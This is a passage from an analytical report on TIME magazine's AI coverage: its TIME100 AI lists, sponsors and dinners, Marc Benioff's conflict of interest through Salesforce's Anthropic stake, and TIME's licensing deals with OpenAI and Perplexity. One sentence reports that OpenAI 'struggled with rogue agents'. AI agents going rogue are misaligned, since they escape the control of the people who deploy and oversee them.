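| Companies and investors | 46 | 35 | 43 |
| Safety researchers and risk campaigners | 8 | 0 | 0 |
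| Critics of present harms | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Officials | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 99 | 47 | 51 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Tristan Harris, who campaigns about both social media and advanced AI, could go in either group of critics. Sulzberger is counted as a critic, the only one in the 2026 column, because his company is suing OpenAI over its use of articles, though he also runs a large business. The Daily Tribune reported 43 "corporate leaders and founders" for 2023, close to the 46 here, although the definitions differ.

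On the 2023 list, people who criticised AI's present harms outnumbered safety researchers and risk campaigners by about two to one. The critics included Sarah Chander, who had criticised OpenAI's lobbying in Perrigo's story that June, and Richard Mathenge, an organiser of the African Content Moderators Union. Counting Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, among the safety researchers would barely narrow the gap. TIME would be unlikely to have chosen so many people who think fear of extinction distracts from more urgent problems if it had wanted to use the list to spread that fear.

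The list reflects whom TIME's staff already knew. Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks had both written for its opinion pages earlier in 2023. Katja Grace, who had also written an opinion piece that year, joined them on the 2024 list. The opinion editors may simply have found influential people before the list was made, but an essay in TIME also adds to a writer's influence.

In 2023, all 25 people in the two groups of critics were listed as shapers or thinkers, and they made up nearly half of those two categories. The list began with executives.

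Among leaders and innovators, companies and investors rose from about three quarters of the names in 2023 to 84% in 2026. Most of the change came from the innovators, who included nine artists and writers in 2023 but only two filmmakers in 2026. At least eight of the 2026 shapers and thinkers also belong with the companies:

- Jack Clark of Anthropic
- Pat Grady and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia Capital
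- Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who all co-founded AI companies
- Alessandra Sala of the picture agency Shutterstock

Companies and investors therefore held at least 51 of the 100 places in 2026, compared with 46 of 99 in 2023. Part of the increase comes from people changing jobs. Li, for example, was on the first list as a Stanford professor.

Two commentaries on the 2026 list drew opposite conclusions about which companies were gaining. The Russian article *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (Вильтовский, 2026) concluded from the absence of Huang and others that the emphasis had moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. The State of AI described the leaders as "stacked with people who own physical objects". The names support the second view. Seven of the 26 leaders, including Larry Ellison of Oracle and Hock Tan of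 Broadcom, run or help run businesses that make chips or operate data centres. The only comparable leader the Daily Tribune named in 2023 was Sandra Rivera of Intel.

The State of AI also described the 2023 leaders as mostly lab founders and academics, but the list in the Daily Tribune gives none of them an academic title. The website also said that critics with institutions behind them, such as Sanders and the trade union leader Liz Shuler, were new in 2026. They are more powerful than most of their predecessors, but the 2023 list already included a union organiser and two members of Congress.

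### The reporters who write the profiles

Each entry on the list has a short profile, and some entries cover more than one person. In 2026, Perrigo wrote nine of the 47 entries for leaders and innovators, including those on Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Musk, Ellison and Jeff Bezos. Harry Booth, Andrew Chow and Tharin Pillay also wrote profiles.

A reporter who has investigated a company knows more about it than a freelancer who is new to it. But an investigation often starts from something the company would rather not discuss, while a profile on a list of influential people has to explain why the person matters, which in business usually means describing their success.

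Perrigo's two pieces on Anthropic in 2026 show the difference. In February he reported that the company was dropping the central promise of its safety policy. According to a summary by 凤凰网, his August profile of the Amodeis covered how Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation and revenue, and how its programming tool, Claude Code, had transformed software engineering. The summary doesn't mention the dropped promise, but this is weak evidence that Perrigo left it out, because a short summary for Chinese readers interested in technology companies would naturally focus on money and products.

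His profile of Musk was less favourable, so a place on the list did not protect Musk from bad news. According to 凤凰网, the profile covered the merger of xAI with SpaceX and the combined company's stock market debut. It also reported that Musk's AI lab had come seventh out of nine model makers, with a C+, in a safety ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

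Some profiles contain original reporting. The State of AI singled out the profile of LeCun, who left Meta to start a company that studies alternatives to scaling up language models. LeCun told TIME that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had phoned him on a Sunday and tried to talk him out of leaving by wishing him luck with raising the money. Zuckerberg might remember the call differently, but the interview made it public.

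The day before the 2026 list appeared, TIME published "Inside OpenAI's Reboot", a long article by Alex Heath. It drew on dozens of interviews and, according to The State of AI, described a company that had lost executives, struggled with rogue agents and fallen behind Anthropic. Altman and two colleagues then appeared first among the leaders on the list. The timing is weak evidence of a bargain between TIME and OpenAI, because a magazine planning an issue about AI would publish its biggest article on the subject that week anyway, and this one was critical of the company.

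### Press releases, dinners and sponsors

On 27 August 2026, the day the list came out, AGIBOT (2026), a robot maker in Shanghai, announced that its chief executive, Deng Taihua, was on it. Shutterstock's *Dr. Alessandra Sala Named to the 2026 TIME100 AI List* (2026) did the same for Sala. The State of AI reasonably inferred that companies had known in advance, since the releases had to be written beforehand. Universities also treat a place on the list as an honour, even when the person listed is a critic. Two of the six people whom Princeton University celebrated in 2023 were Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI.

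TIME encourages them to. In February 2025 it gave four people TIME100 AI Impact Awards at an invitation-only gala in Dubai. Its chief executive, Jessica Sibley, said the company was "proud to spotlight" people at the forefront of the technology (TIME, 2025). TIME can defend a list by saying that it measures influence and not merit, but that defence hardly works for an award. Sibley also thanked TIME's partners at the World Governments Summit, which the government of the United Arab Emirates runs. The Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, had been on the first list, but that was 17 months before the gala, and he was an obvious choice for a magazine that wanted officials from outside the West.

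Sponsors have been involved since the first list. On 12 October 2023, five weeks after publishing it, TIME held a dinner in San Francisco to honour women working in AI. The dinner was "presented by Meta", according to TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023), and the more than 60 guests included a Meta vice president and several women from the list. Six days later, TIME and Meta held a breakfast for marketing executives, where Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief, conducted an interview. An editor who works at a sponsor's event lends the sponsor some of his journalistic credibility, even if he asks good questions.

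If Meta was also paying for places on the list, it got only one of the 99, which went to LeCun and not Zuckerberg. Google and its lab DeepMind had six, and OpenAI had five.

For 2026, The State of AI named the consulting firm Deloitte as premier sponsor, and the travel site Booking.com and the technology services company Cognizant as "signature partners". TIME planned a dinner in San Francisco on 14 September, with the heads of Deloitte's consulting business, Booking.com's parent company and Cognizant speaking alongside people from the list. The State of AI found no sign that sponsors affected who made the list, and none of the 51 leaders and innovators worked for any of the three. The sponsors were paying to mix with influential people and for a chance to be seen as their equals.

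This gives TIME, which relies heavily on events, a reason to stay on good terms with the people on its lists, since a dinner for AI leaders is worth little if they don't come. The State of AI called filling the room the list's "second job". TIME also held AI events in Davos, Cannes and New York that year and planned a forum in Washington for 2027. Salesforce, whose AI chief Clara Shih was on the first list, advertised Jacobs and Javed as speakers at one of its own conferences.

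The money may also pay for journalism. In the letter introducing the 2026 list, Jacobs announced that TIME was hiring more AI reporters in London, Washington and San Francisco and planned to publish its AI newsletter five days a week. Some of those reporters will probably write things that the dinner guests dislike. If guests stopped coming because of the coverage, TIME would have to choose between keeping them and continuing the coverage, but no such case has become public.

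The TIME100 AI is one of several TIME lists. In April 2026 TIME named the ten most influential AI companies, and seven of the ten that TechNode listed had someone among the TIME100 AI's leaders or innovators that August. Dario and Daniela Amodei were also on that year's general TIME100, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sundar Pichai, MrBeast, Sarah Friar, Dario Amodei, Neal Mohan* (2026). By September TIME had added its list of technology executives. Each choice is easy to defend, since Anthropic is plainly influential, but together the lists mean that a successful lab can expect recognition from TIME every few months, while TIME may investigate it once a year.

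### The Architects of AI

TIME's best-known honour is Person of the Year, which goes back to 1927. It has the same ambiguity as the lists, because TIME has always said it picks whoever did most to shape the year, for good or ill. It chose Adolf Hitler for 1938. On 11 December 2025 it chose the "Architects of AI", who included Altman, Huang and Su, according to TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year*. As of 5 December 2026, TIME had not named its 2026 choice.

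Jacobs chose the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI", as quoted in Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025), rather than the technology itself, although TIME had picked the personal computer in 1982. There is a good reason to name people. Writers often discuss AI as though it were developing by itself, and naming the people behind it reminds readers that someone is making the decisions and can be held responsible for them. Jacobs had made a similar point about the lists in his letter for the 2025 edition (TIME, 2025), where he wrote that people, "not machines", would determine the direction of AI.

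But TIME's announcement mostly praised the architects and did not sound like an attempt to hold anyone responsible. It honoured them "for wowing and worrying humanity, for transforming the present and transcending the possible", in which "worrying" is the only critical word.

South Asian Daily reported that the choice drew warnings from experts who thought AI was developing too fast, including Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. His warning implies that he agrees with TIME that these companies are influential, but he and Jacobs disagree about what should happen next.

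Jacobs came close to taking a position on that when he wrote that 2025 was the year when it became clear that "there will be no turning back". He may only have meant that nobody can uninvent the technology. Taken at face value, though, the sentence is a prediction by TIME's editor, under his own name in the magazine's most famous feature, that the halt Yudkowsky asked for will not happen. Read that way, it is a strong example of TIME treating a disputed forecast as settled, and the forecast favours the companies.

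## Ownership by Salesforce's chief executive as a conflict of interest

TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, whose stake in Anthropic is worth billions of dollars, and TIME's reporters regularly write about Anthropic and its competitors. Jacobs wrote that there is "no turning back" from AI, which, if true, would benefit people who have invested in it, including Benioff.

### Conflict, disclosure and interference

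A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest when that company appears in her court, even if she would rule the same way without them. Disclosing the shares lets both sides watch for bias, but the conflict remains because she still owns them. She acts corruptly only if she rules for the company because of her shares.

TIME can't avoid the conflict as a judge can, by passing the case to a colleague, because a news magazine that refused to write about Anthropic would leave out one of the most important companies in AI. The conflict will last as long as Benioff owns the magazine and Salesforce owns shares in Anthropic.

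Owner interference, the equivalent of a judge's corrupt ruling, occurs when the owner or someone acting for him changes what the publication prints, for example by ordering a story, stopping one or asking for a kinder headline. An owner can also influence coverage without interfering, if editors guess what he would like and do it without being asked. Outsiders can hardly detect this because nobody gives an order.

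Critics of the press often assume that an owner with a conflict of interest interferes with coverage. In 2018, Fortune reported that Donald Trump had called the Washington Post, which belongs to Jeff Bezos, an "expensive lobbyist" for Amazon. Bezos did have a conflict of interest, but to show that the Post was lobbying, Trump would have needed to point to coverage that was different because of Amazon's interests.

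### The purchase, the promise and the sale talks

Marc and Lynne Benioff agreed to buy TIME from the publisher Meredith in September 2018 for $190 million in cash. They bought it personally, and the deal was unrelated to Salesforce, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The two businesses are connected through Marc Benioff, not through shares in each other. He can't have bought TIME to promote Anthropic, which did not yet exist. The conflict of interest over Anthropic began more than four years later, when Salesforce first invested in it.

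The Benioffs promised to leave journalistic decisions to TIME's "current executive leadership team", which has since changed. Edward Felsenthal, the previous editor in chief, now also works in Benioff's office at Salesforce, which would make it easy to pass messages from the company to the magazine, though nothing suggests that anyone has. The Benioffs have not publicly withdrawn their promise, but readers cannot enforce it.

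In November 2024, *Marc Benioff is in talks to sell media company Time*, a CNBC story carried by NBC New York, reported that the Greek media company Antenna Group had begun talks to buy the magazine from the Benioffs. One person familiar with the talks said they had centred on a price of about $150 million, $40 million less than the Benioffs had paid. A TIME spokesperson said there was no agreement to sell, and Benioff said in December that there was no deal on the table. Both statements are compatible with early talks that ended without a deal.

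A sale would have ended the conflict. But the Benioffs kept the magazine, and TIME's *Marc Benioff* page still describes him as its owner.

### What Salesforce's stake in Anthropic is worth

Salesforce invests in start-ups through a subsidiary, Salesforce Ventures. In *Behind the Investment*, published on 12 February 2026, Salesforce Ventures said it had first invested in Anthropic in early 2023, during the Series C funding round, and had invested in every later round up to Series G, which had just closed.

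Salesforce first invested roughly $50 million in Anthropic, about a quarter of what the Benioffs had paid for TIME. By June 2026 its whole stake was worth about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion at the time, so Salesforce owned about half of one percent of it.

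The Next Web wrote that Salesforce's original $50 million had grown roughly a hundredfold, but this leaves out the money Salesforce added later. The video-call company Zoom put about $51 million into the same Series C round, and its stake had grown roughly 25-fold, to about $1.3 billion. If Salesforce paid a similar price, its first $50 million accounts for only about a quarter of the $5 billion, and the rest comes from later investments. Salesforce made those investments when Benioff already owned TIME and TIME was already covering Anthropic closely.

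The article also overstated how much of Salesforce's portfolio the stake made up. Salesforce valued all its strategic investments, in hundreds of companies, at $7.8 billion at the end of April, according to its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Next Web divided the $5 billion by that total and got about two thirds. But that total predated a funding round that more than doubled Anthropic's valuation. The round must have added at least $2 billion to the portfolio, so the true proportion is closer to half.

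Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and their closing price that day valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If Salesforce still held about the same proportion, its stake was then worth nearly $9 billion. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the stake worth $10 billion or a little more. The price has moved sharply in both directions since the flotation, so these figures could soon be out of date.

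Salesforce's profits already include gains on its investments. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, these gains added $263 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and net income was $2.09 billion. The gains came from the whole portfolio, not just Anthropic. The company's most recent results cover the quarter to 31 October 2026, so they don't include the flotation.

### Benioff's indirect share

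The $5 billion belongs to Salesforce's shareholders, and Benioff has a claim on it only in proportion to the shares he owns. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gave the company's quarterly net income as $2.03 billion, or $2.47 a share, which works out to about 820 million shares.

Each 1% of Salesforce, or about 8.2 million shares, therefore represented an indirect interest in Anthropic worth about $50 million in June and $100 million in early December. In June, Benioff would have needed to own 3% of Salesforce for his indirect interest to equal the $150 million that Antenna was discussing for all of TIME. By December he would have needed only about 1.5%, and neither holding would be large for a founder who still runs the company.

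Although that comparison makes the conflict look serious, Benioff's motive depends on how much he could gain by slanting TIME's coverage. If he owns 2% of Salesforce, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would make him about $2 million richer on paper at December prices. If readers discovered the slant and TIME lost a tenth of its value, the Benioffs would bear the whole loss of about $15 million because they own the magazine outright. To offset that loss, TIME's articles would have to raise Anthropic's value by about 7.5%, or more than $150 billion, but no magazine has that much influence over a company's share price.

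A loss of a tenth is a guess, but it has some precedent. In the autumn of 2024, the Washington Post lost more than 10% of its subscribers within days of deciding not to endorse a presidential candidate, according to NPR figures cited by CNBC. Losing a tenth of subscribers is not the same as losing a tenth of value, and TIME depends less on subscriptions than a newspaper does. Still, readers can punish a publication quickly when they distrust its owner.

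This calculation leaves out Benioff's larger interest, Salesforce itself. The company expects more than $46 billion in revenue this financial year and now builds some of its most important products on Anthropic's models. A more plausible worry than the share price is that a harsh article in TIME might annoy a business partner, who might then complain to Benioff.

### Partners and competitors

The partnership has grown quickly. In October 2025, Salesforce (2025) announced that Claude would be a preferred model for its customers in regulated industries such as finance and health care. On 26 August 2026, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which lets salespeople work with their Salesforce data from inside Claude. Claude also became the default model in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. Anthropic, in turn, uses Slack and Salesforce's customer-management software.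 In the announcement, Benioff called Claude "the world's #1 AI".

Benioff has said that Salesforce will spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026. As a customer, Salesforce benefits when several labs compete to offer it good models at low prices. It would lose some of that advantage if Anthropic drove its rivals out of business, though Salesforce's shares in Anthropic would gain value.

Anthropic could also become a competitor to Salesforce. Some investors fear that companies will stop paying for business software once AI models can do the same work, and Benioff has had to reassure them. According to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, he told analysts on a call that it was "a false narrative" that language models had put Salesforce's core business in jeopardy. A TIME article about how much office work Claude can do might therefore please Anthropic's shareholders but alarm those of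 Salesforce, where Benioff has much more at stake.

Benioff also has good relations with OpenAI. At Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, in September 2026, Dario Amodei joined him during his keynote, and Benioff interviewed Sam Altman on stage later that day. Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, noted that Salesforce invests in some AI companies. An owner who wants the heads of both leading labs at his conference has a reason to avoid offending either. If that affected TIME at all, it would more likely make the magazine gentle with the whole industry than lead it to favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

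### What TIME tells its readers

TIME has disclosed Salesforce's investment several times. Jacobs mentioned it in his letter about the first TIME100 AI list in 2023, and Billy Perrigo did so in his May 2024 article on Anthropic's governance. That September, TIME added a line beneath Perrigo's profile of Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic's investors included "Salesforce, where TIME co-chair and owner Marc Benioff is CEO". Longterm Wiki's *TIME100 Most Influential Companies* preserves a short item on Anthropic from TIME's June 2025 list of influential companies, with the same wording beneath it.

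These disclosures are clear, and they name Benioff, not only Salesforce. They also appear under partly favourable articles, where readers need them most. But the wording stayed the same as the investment grew, and readers learn from it only that Salesforce is an investor, not how much it has invested.

The line also leaves out the business relationship, which became much more important after June 2025. TIME published its profile of Dario and Daniela Amodei on 27 August 2026, the day after Salesforce announced Claudeforce. By then, full disclosure would have required only one extra sentence, saying that the owner's company was Anthropic's investor, customer, supplier and partner.

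Deciding which stories need a disclosure is harder. CNBC's article on the talks to sell TIME mentioned in passing that the cable company Comcast might spin off some of its channels. At the end, CNBC disclosed that Comcast owned CNBC's parent company. If TIME followed the same rule, it would add its disclosure to any article that mentioned Anthropic, however briefly.

Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, had already invested in Anthropic when Perrigo reported on OpenAI's lobbying in June 2023, and bad news for OpenAI can help its rivals. The stake was small then, and the documents would have proved the same thing whoever owned the magazine. But readers of a damaging story about OpenAI have as much reason to know about the investment as readers of a flattering one about Anthropic. TIME could inform both by putting a permanent note about the investment on all its AI coverage.

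Disclosure also can't fix how close TIME and Salesforce sometimes look. Salesforce Ventures' post celebrating its investment in Anthropic includes a photograph from Dreamforce 2024 of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, with a senior Salesforce executive and Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief. Editors often moderate discussions at conferences, and Jacobs may have asked difficult questions. But his picture still appeared in an investor's promotion of its stake in a company that his reporters cover.

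### Benioff as a contributor

Benioff's clearest use of TIME has been to write for it. His author page there lists 12 articles, 11 of them published since he bought the magazine, on subjects such as coral reefs, tree planting and friends who had died. Five appeared in 2025, including two about AI. TIME published all of them in Ideas, its opinion section, and his biography on the page gives his jobs at both Salesforce and TIME.

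In August 2025 Benioff wrote about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and called the new era "the most significant transformation of work in history". Salesforce sells such systems under the name Agentforce, which was bringing in $1.2 billion a year by mid-2026. In September 2025 he and a co-author argued in TIME's Ideas section that AI was revolutionising health care but could not replace doctors.

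Writing for TIME does not clearly break Benioff's promise to stay out of journalistic decisions, and he had written for the magazine once before he owned it. But an opinion editor has to decide whether to accept each submission, and it must be difficult to reject one from TIME's owner. Other software executives who believe in AI agents have to persuade an editor that their argument deserves the space. Benioff's articles are the best evidence that ownership gives him an advantage in TIME's pages, but they are opinion pieces under his own name and provide little evidence of how reporters treat Anthropic.

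### His views on AI risk and regulation

Any campaign by TIME about the danger of extinction gets little encouragement from its owner, Marc Benioff. In his interview with Herrera in September 2026, Benioff dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over that worry shortly before, and much of Silicon Valley was discussing it. In an undated interview, Masters of Scale's *Marc Benioff*, he said there was a "fantasyland" to the current story about AI.

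He is more concerned about ordinary harm. He told Herrera that society should hold companies responsible for their products "before people are hurt", and he compared AI's problems with the early mistakes of social media companies. He thought courts could use product liability law, as they do when a faulty car injures someone. He also suggested ranking companies by their ethical standards. But he declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies, and put most of the responsibility on the companies, since only they know what happens in their labs.

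That last argument could equally support regulation. If outsiders can't see what happens in a lab, they can't tell whether it is behaving responsibly, and a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt. Benioff's preference for liability is not obviously selfish, because Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses and could face such lawsuits itself.

His view differs from Amodei's, who argued at the same conference that companies should pace the development of their most advanced models. It differs even more from the opinion articles about extinction that TIME published between 2023 and 2025. The proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay would have stopped Anthropic from training new models just as Salesforce was beginning to invest, so an owner who controlled the opinion pages would have had good reason to reject the essay.

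Salesforce Ventures wrote that it realised Anthropic's approach to safety was "a key selling point" after showing it to executives at large companies. This gives some support to the theory that fear of AI helps Anthropic against less cautious rivals. But those executives wanted control over what a model would do in their own businesses, which doesn't show that warnings of human extinction would attract them. For the theory to hold, Benioff would also have to promote a fear in his magazine that he dismisses in interviews.

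TIME has itself printed a version of the suspicion. In his 2024 profile of Amodei, Perrigo described the argument that labs must build powerful models to make them safe, and wrote that it "may be true, but it's also good for business". The disclosure about Salesforce appears just below that remark.

### The UN commission and the 2026 list

In July 2026, Benioff became co-chair of a commission convened by the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The other co-chair is Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the vice-chair is Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who leads the ITU. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) described the commission as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with politicians from around the world. According to the ITU, commissioners at the first meeting called for urgent action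 on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI.

Eight weeks after the commission's launch, TIME published its 2026 list of influential people in AI, with Bogdan-Martin first among the "shapers". Harry Booth wrote her profile. Bogdan-Martin had just started working with TIME's owner, so some readers might understandably find the honour suspicious.

But she was a reasonable choice even without Benioff's help. She runs a UN agency that holds a large annual summit on AI, and TIME has included public officials since the first list. The commission's membership is a rough check on whether working with Benioff gets people onto the list. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) names 44 founding members, including Benioff and the heads of Amazon, Qualcomm and the AI company Cohere. None of the 44 is among the 51 people TIME chose as leaders and innovators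 that year. Another member, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, was left off the list, which surprised people. Jack Clark of Anthropic is on the commission and appears elsewhere on the list, but he would be a natural choice for any list of people who shape AI policy.

Bogdan-Martin's place therefore looks like a coincidence. TIME should still disclose the connection when it writes about her, for the same reason it discloses the investment in Anthropic. Readers who discover such a link on their own tend to assume the publication was hiding it.

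Either coordination or ordinary scheduling could explain the odd timing of three events in late August. Salesforce announced Claudeforce on the 26th, the same day that TIME published its long, critical article on OpenAI, and TIME honoured the Amodeis in its annual list on the 27th. TIME publishes the list at about the same time every year after months of research, and Salesforce was preparing for Dreamforce, three weeks later. The list also put Altman and two of his colleagues ahead of the Amodeis, which would be a surprising choice if TIME were trying to help Anthropic.

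### From the stake to the coverage

Someone who believes that Salesforce's investment has made TIME biased towards Anthropic has to establish several things:

- Benioff gains when Anthropic does well.
- He cares enough about that gain to risk TIME's reputation.
- He influences what editors print, or they act on what they think he wants.
- TIME's coverage of Anthropic is kinder than it would be under another owner.

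The first is plainly true. The second is doubtful if he cares only about the share price, for the reasons given above, but people also do favours for friends and business partners without calculating the return.

Benioff and his wife ultimately control who runs TIME, and any editor there knows this. But there is no documented case of his ordering, softening or stopping an article about an AI company, and no TIME journalist has publicly described pressure to do so. Journalists who leave a publication are often glad to describe such interference, so the lack of accounts is some evidence that it hasn't happened, though some former staff may have signed agreements not to talk or may want to work there again.

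TIME's choice of Donald Trump as its 2024 Person of the Year shows that an owner's enthusiasm for a decision is little evidence that he influenced it. Benioff had been an outspoken critic of Trump, but he publicly congratulated him after the announcement and looked forward to "working together", according to Mediaite's *Billionaire Owner of TIME Tells Trump ‘We Look Forward To Working Together’*. Jacobs had said earlier that day that it was "an obvious decision for those of us at TIME". The magazine normally chooses newly elected presidents, so his account is easy to believe. Whether or not Benioff had any part in the decision, he took advantage of it, and it helped his relations with the incoming president.

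The last claim cannot be tested directly, because nobody can see what TIME would have printed under the Antenna Group. But we can check whether TIME became gentler as Salesforce's stake in Anthropic grew. TIME's two investigations of OpenAI date from 2023, when Salesforce had invested little or nothing in Anthropic. Its most admiring article on Anthropic, the cover story that the newsletter Breaker criticised, came out in March 2026, when the stake was worth perhaps $2 billion. We would expect this pattern if the stake influenced TIME's coverage.

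The cover story also appeared at a useful time for investors, since Anthropic said that the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. But Booth and Perrigo were already working on the story by then, so TIME can't have commissioned it in response. Anthropic had also grown much bigger and more successful since 2023, and most American business magazines would have wanted it on the cover.

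Other articles don't fit the pattern. The June 2025 item on Anthropic quoted its chief scientist's claim that the company's safety policy had improved the industry, but also described the policy as "voluntary and non-binding". Perrigo's exclusive about the dropped safety pledge appeared 12 days after Salesforce Ventures praised Anthropic for proving that a commitment to "culture and trust" could survive rapid growth.

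## TIME's commercial agreements with AI companies

TIME has deals with AI companies, including OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon, and through them it gets money, technology or readers from companies that its journalists cover. Salesforce's gains on Anthropic go to Salesforce's shareholders, not to TIME.

TIME's agreements with AI companies make it commercially dependent on them, which could affect coverage even if Benioff sold the magazine. A partner can refuse to renew a contract, and the loss would reduce the budget that pays the reporters. The agreements and Benioff's ownership also create pressure to favour different companies. Salesforce's shares in Anthropic give TIME's owner a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, while TIME's best-known licence is with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

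TIME does not publish what it earns from AI companies. It expected events and related digital revenue to supply half of its 2026 income, so the other half must come from licences, print, subscriptions and ordinary advertising. *TIME Accelerates Revenue Growth, Business Diversification and Global Expansion in 2026* (Sibley, 2026) reported double-digit growth. TIME could probably survive losing one contract, but it would still prefer to keep it.

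### The OpenAI licence

OpenAI announced a "multi-year content deal and strategic partnership" with TIME on 27 June 2024, a year and a week after Perrigo's report on the company's lobbying. According to OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* (2024), OpenAI would get current articles and 101 years of archives "to enhance its products" and to display in answers with a citation and a link to TIME's website. TIME would get access to OpenAI's technology to build its own products, and would give OpenAI feedback on how ChatGPT handles journalism.

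OpenAI did not mention training in its announcement. Axios' *Time strikes licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) reported, based on a statement from TIME, that OpenAI could use TIME's archives to train its language models.

Training and display are very different uses of TIME's articles. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the articles' text. The model learns facts and phrasing but keeps no reliable record of their source, so it may not credit TIME correctly, and OpenAI can't easily remove what the model learned from the articles when the contract ends. In display, the system looks up articles relevant to a user's question, gives passages from them to the model and links to the source. OpenAI can stop doing this the day the contract ends.

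*Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that TIME supplies its partners through what its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, called "streams of content", which include only material that the partners want and TIME has the right to license. TIME presumably can't pass on a photograph that it has only licensed from an agency.

Neither company has disclosed the price or the end date. Axios noted that OpenAI's earlier deals had included payment, and Thorpe (2026) wrote in *Inside TIME’s rollout of its TIMEAI interactive agent* that TIME's licences secure revenue as well as attribution. According to CJR's *An AI Chatbot Joins Time* (2024), OpenAI had reportedly spent $300 million on deals with publishers by December 2024, including a five-year deal with News Corp valued at $250 million. TIME's deal could be worth more than the remaining $50 million,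 because a total based on press reports would miss any deal with an undisclosed value.

It is also unclear how firm the promise of links is. Digiday's *The art of negotiating AI deals, according to Time COO Mark Howard* reports that Howard told a publishing conference in 2024 that he always discussed attribution and links with AI companies, but that contracts did not yet guarantee them. Yet OpenAI had publicly promised TIME both. Perhaps he meant that no contract guaranteed a certain number of visitors, which is what a publisher most needs from a link.

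On 3 December 2026, the British publisher Future (2026) announced that it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI. By then there was no sign of a similar announcement about TIME, whose licence was nearly two and a half years old.

### Perplexity and the other deals

Perplexity, which answers questions by summarising web pages, started a Publishers' Program in July 2024 after a series of plagiarism controversies. Nieman Lab listed TIME among the first six partners. Advertisers would pay to place suggested follow-up questions beneath an answer, and a publisher whose work appeared in the answer would get a "double-digit percentage" of the revenue, according to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity launches ad revenue sharing program for publishers*. Partners also got free use of Perplexity's business product and developer tools. The first partners would keep their percentage even if Perplexity later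 offered newcomers less, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity.ai promises select publishers ad revenue, but risks media diversity*.

Perplexity wound down its advertising in early 2026 because of concerns about trust, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, which left a guaranteed percentage of that revenue worth little. By then it had a second scheme, a subscription called Comet Plus. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reported that Comet Plus would pass 80% of its fees to participating publishers, starting with a pool of $42.5 million. Digiday named TIME among the publishers in the older programme, whose feedback had shaped the new one. TIME's earnings from either scheme are not public.

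Howard said that TIME had signed six AI deals in 2024 and was negotiating about half a dozen more. One was with ProRata.ai, which planned to share its chatbot's subscription income with publishers but had not worked out how it would make money. Howard called signing "a little bit of a leap of faith". Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* (2025) named Amazon as another partner but gave no terms.

### Products built with AI companies

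TIME also uses its partners' technology. In December 2024, alongside its Person of the Year article on Donald Trump, it launched TIME AI, a set of tools that could summarise and translate that article and earlier ones in the series, and answer questions about them. TIME (2024) said it had built the tools with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software to AI developers, and that OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs also provided features. The chatbot kept closely to its subject, and refused to answer when CJR's reporter asked it for the capital of Egypt.

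The TIME AI Agent followed in November 2025. It draws on about 750,000 items from the archive, works in 13 languages and can turn articles into audio. In *The Story Behind the TIME AI Agent*, Howard (2025) suggested that readers might use it to stage a debate, based on past coverage, about whether AI is good for humanity. The agent earned nothing at launch, but TIME hoped to sell sponsorships and license the software to other publishers. "We'd like to have an enterprise technology business, right?" Jacobs, the editor in chief, told Axios. That is an odd remark from an editor whose reporters cover companies that sell such technology.

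These products probably create less dependence than a licence does. The financial terms with Scale AI are undisclosed. But a publisher can usually replace a software supplier, and several companies offer similar tools. Scale AI benefits from the publicity, and its chief executive told Axios that TIME was "miles ahead" in using AI to improve how people experience journalism.

### Advertising to AI agents

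Since the summer of 2026, TIME has kept a second, plain-text version of its website for approved AI agents, the programs that fetch pages for chatbots and search tools. On 28 July it began selling advertisements in this version, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first advertisers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. TIME has approved about 70 agents.

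The advertising company Mobian writes each advertisement from the client's brief, as a set of facts, questions and answers. The client approves it, and TIME places one advertisement on a page. Mobian then asks AI search tools the same questions and checks whether they mention the brand, and how favourably and accurately they describe it. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported that TIME charges a premium but won't disclose the price. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, found the advertisements on roughly a quarter of the pages it fetched.

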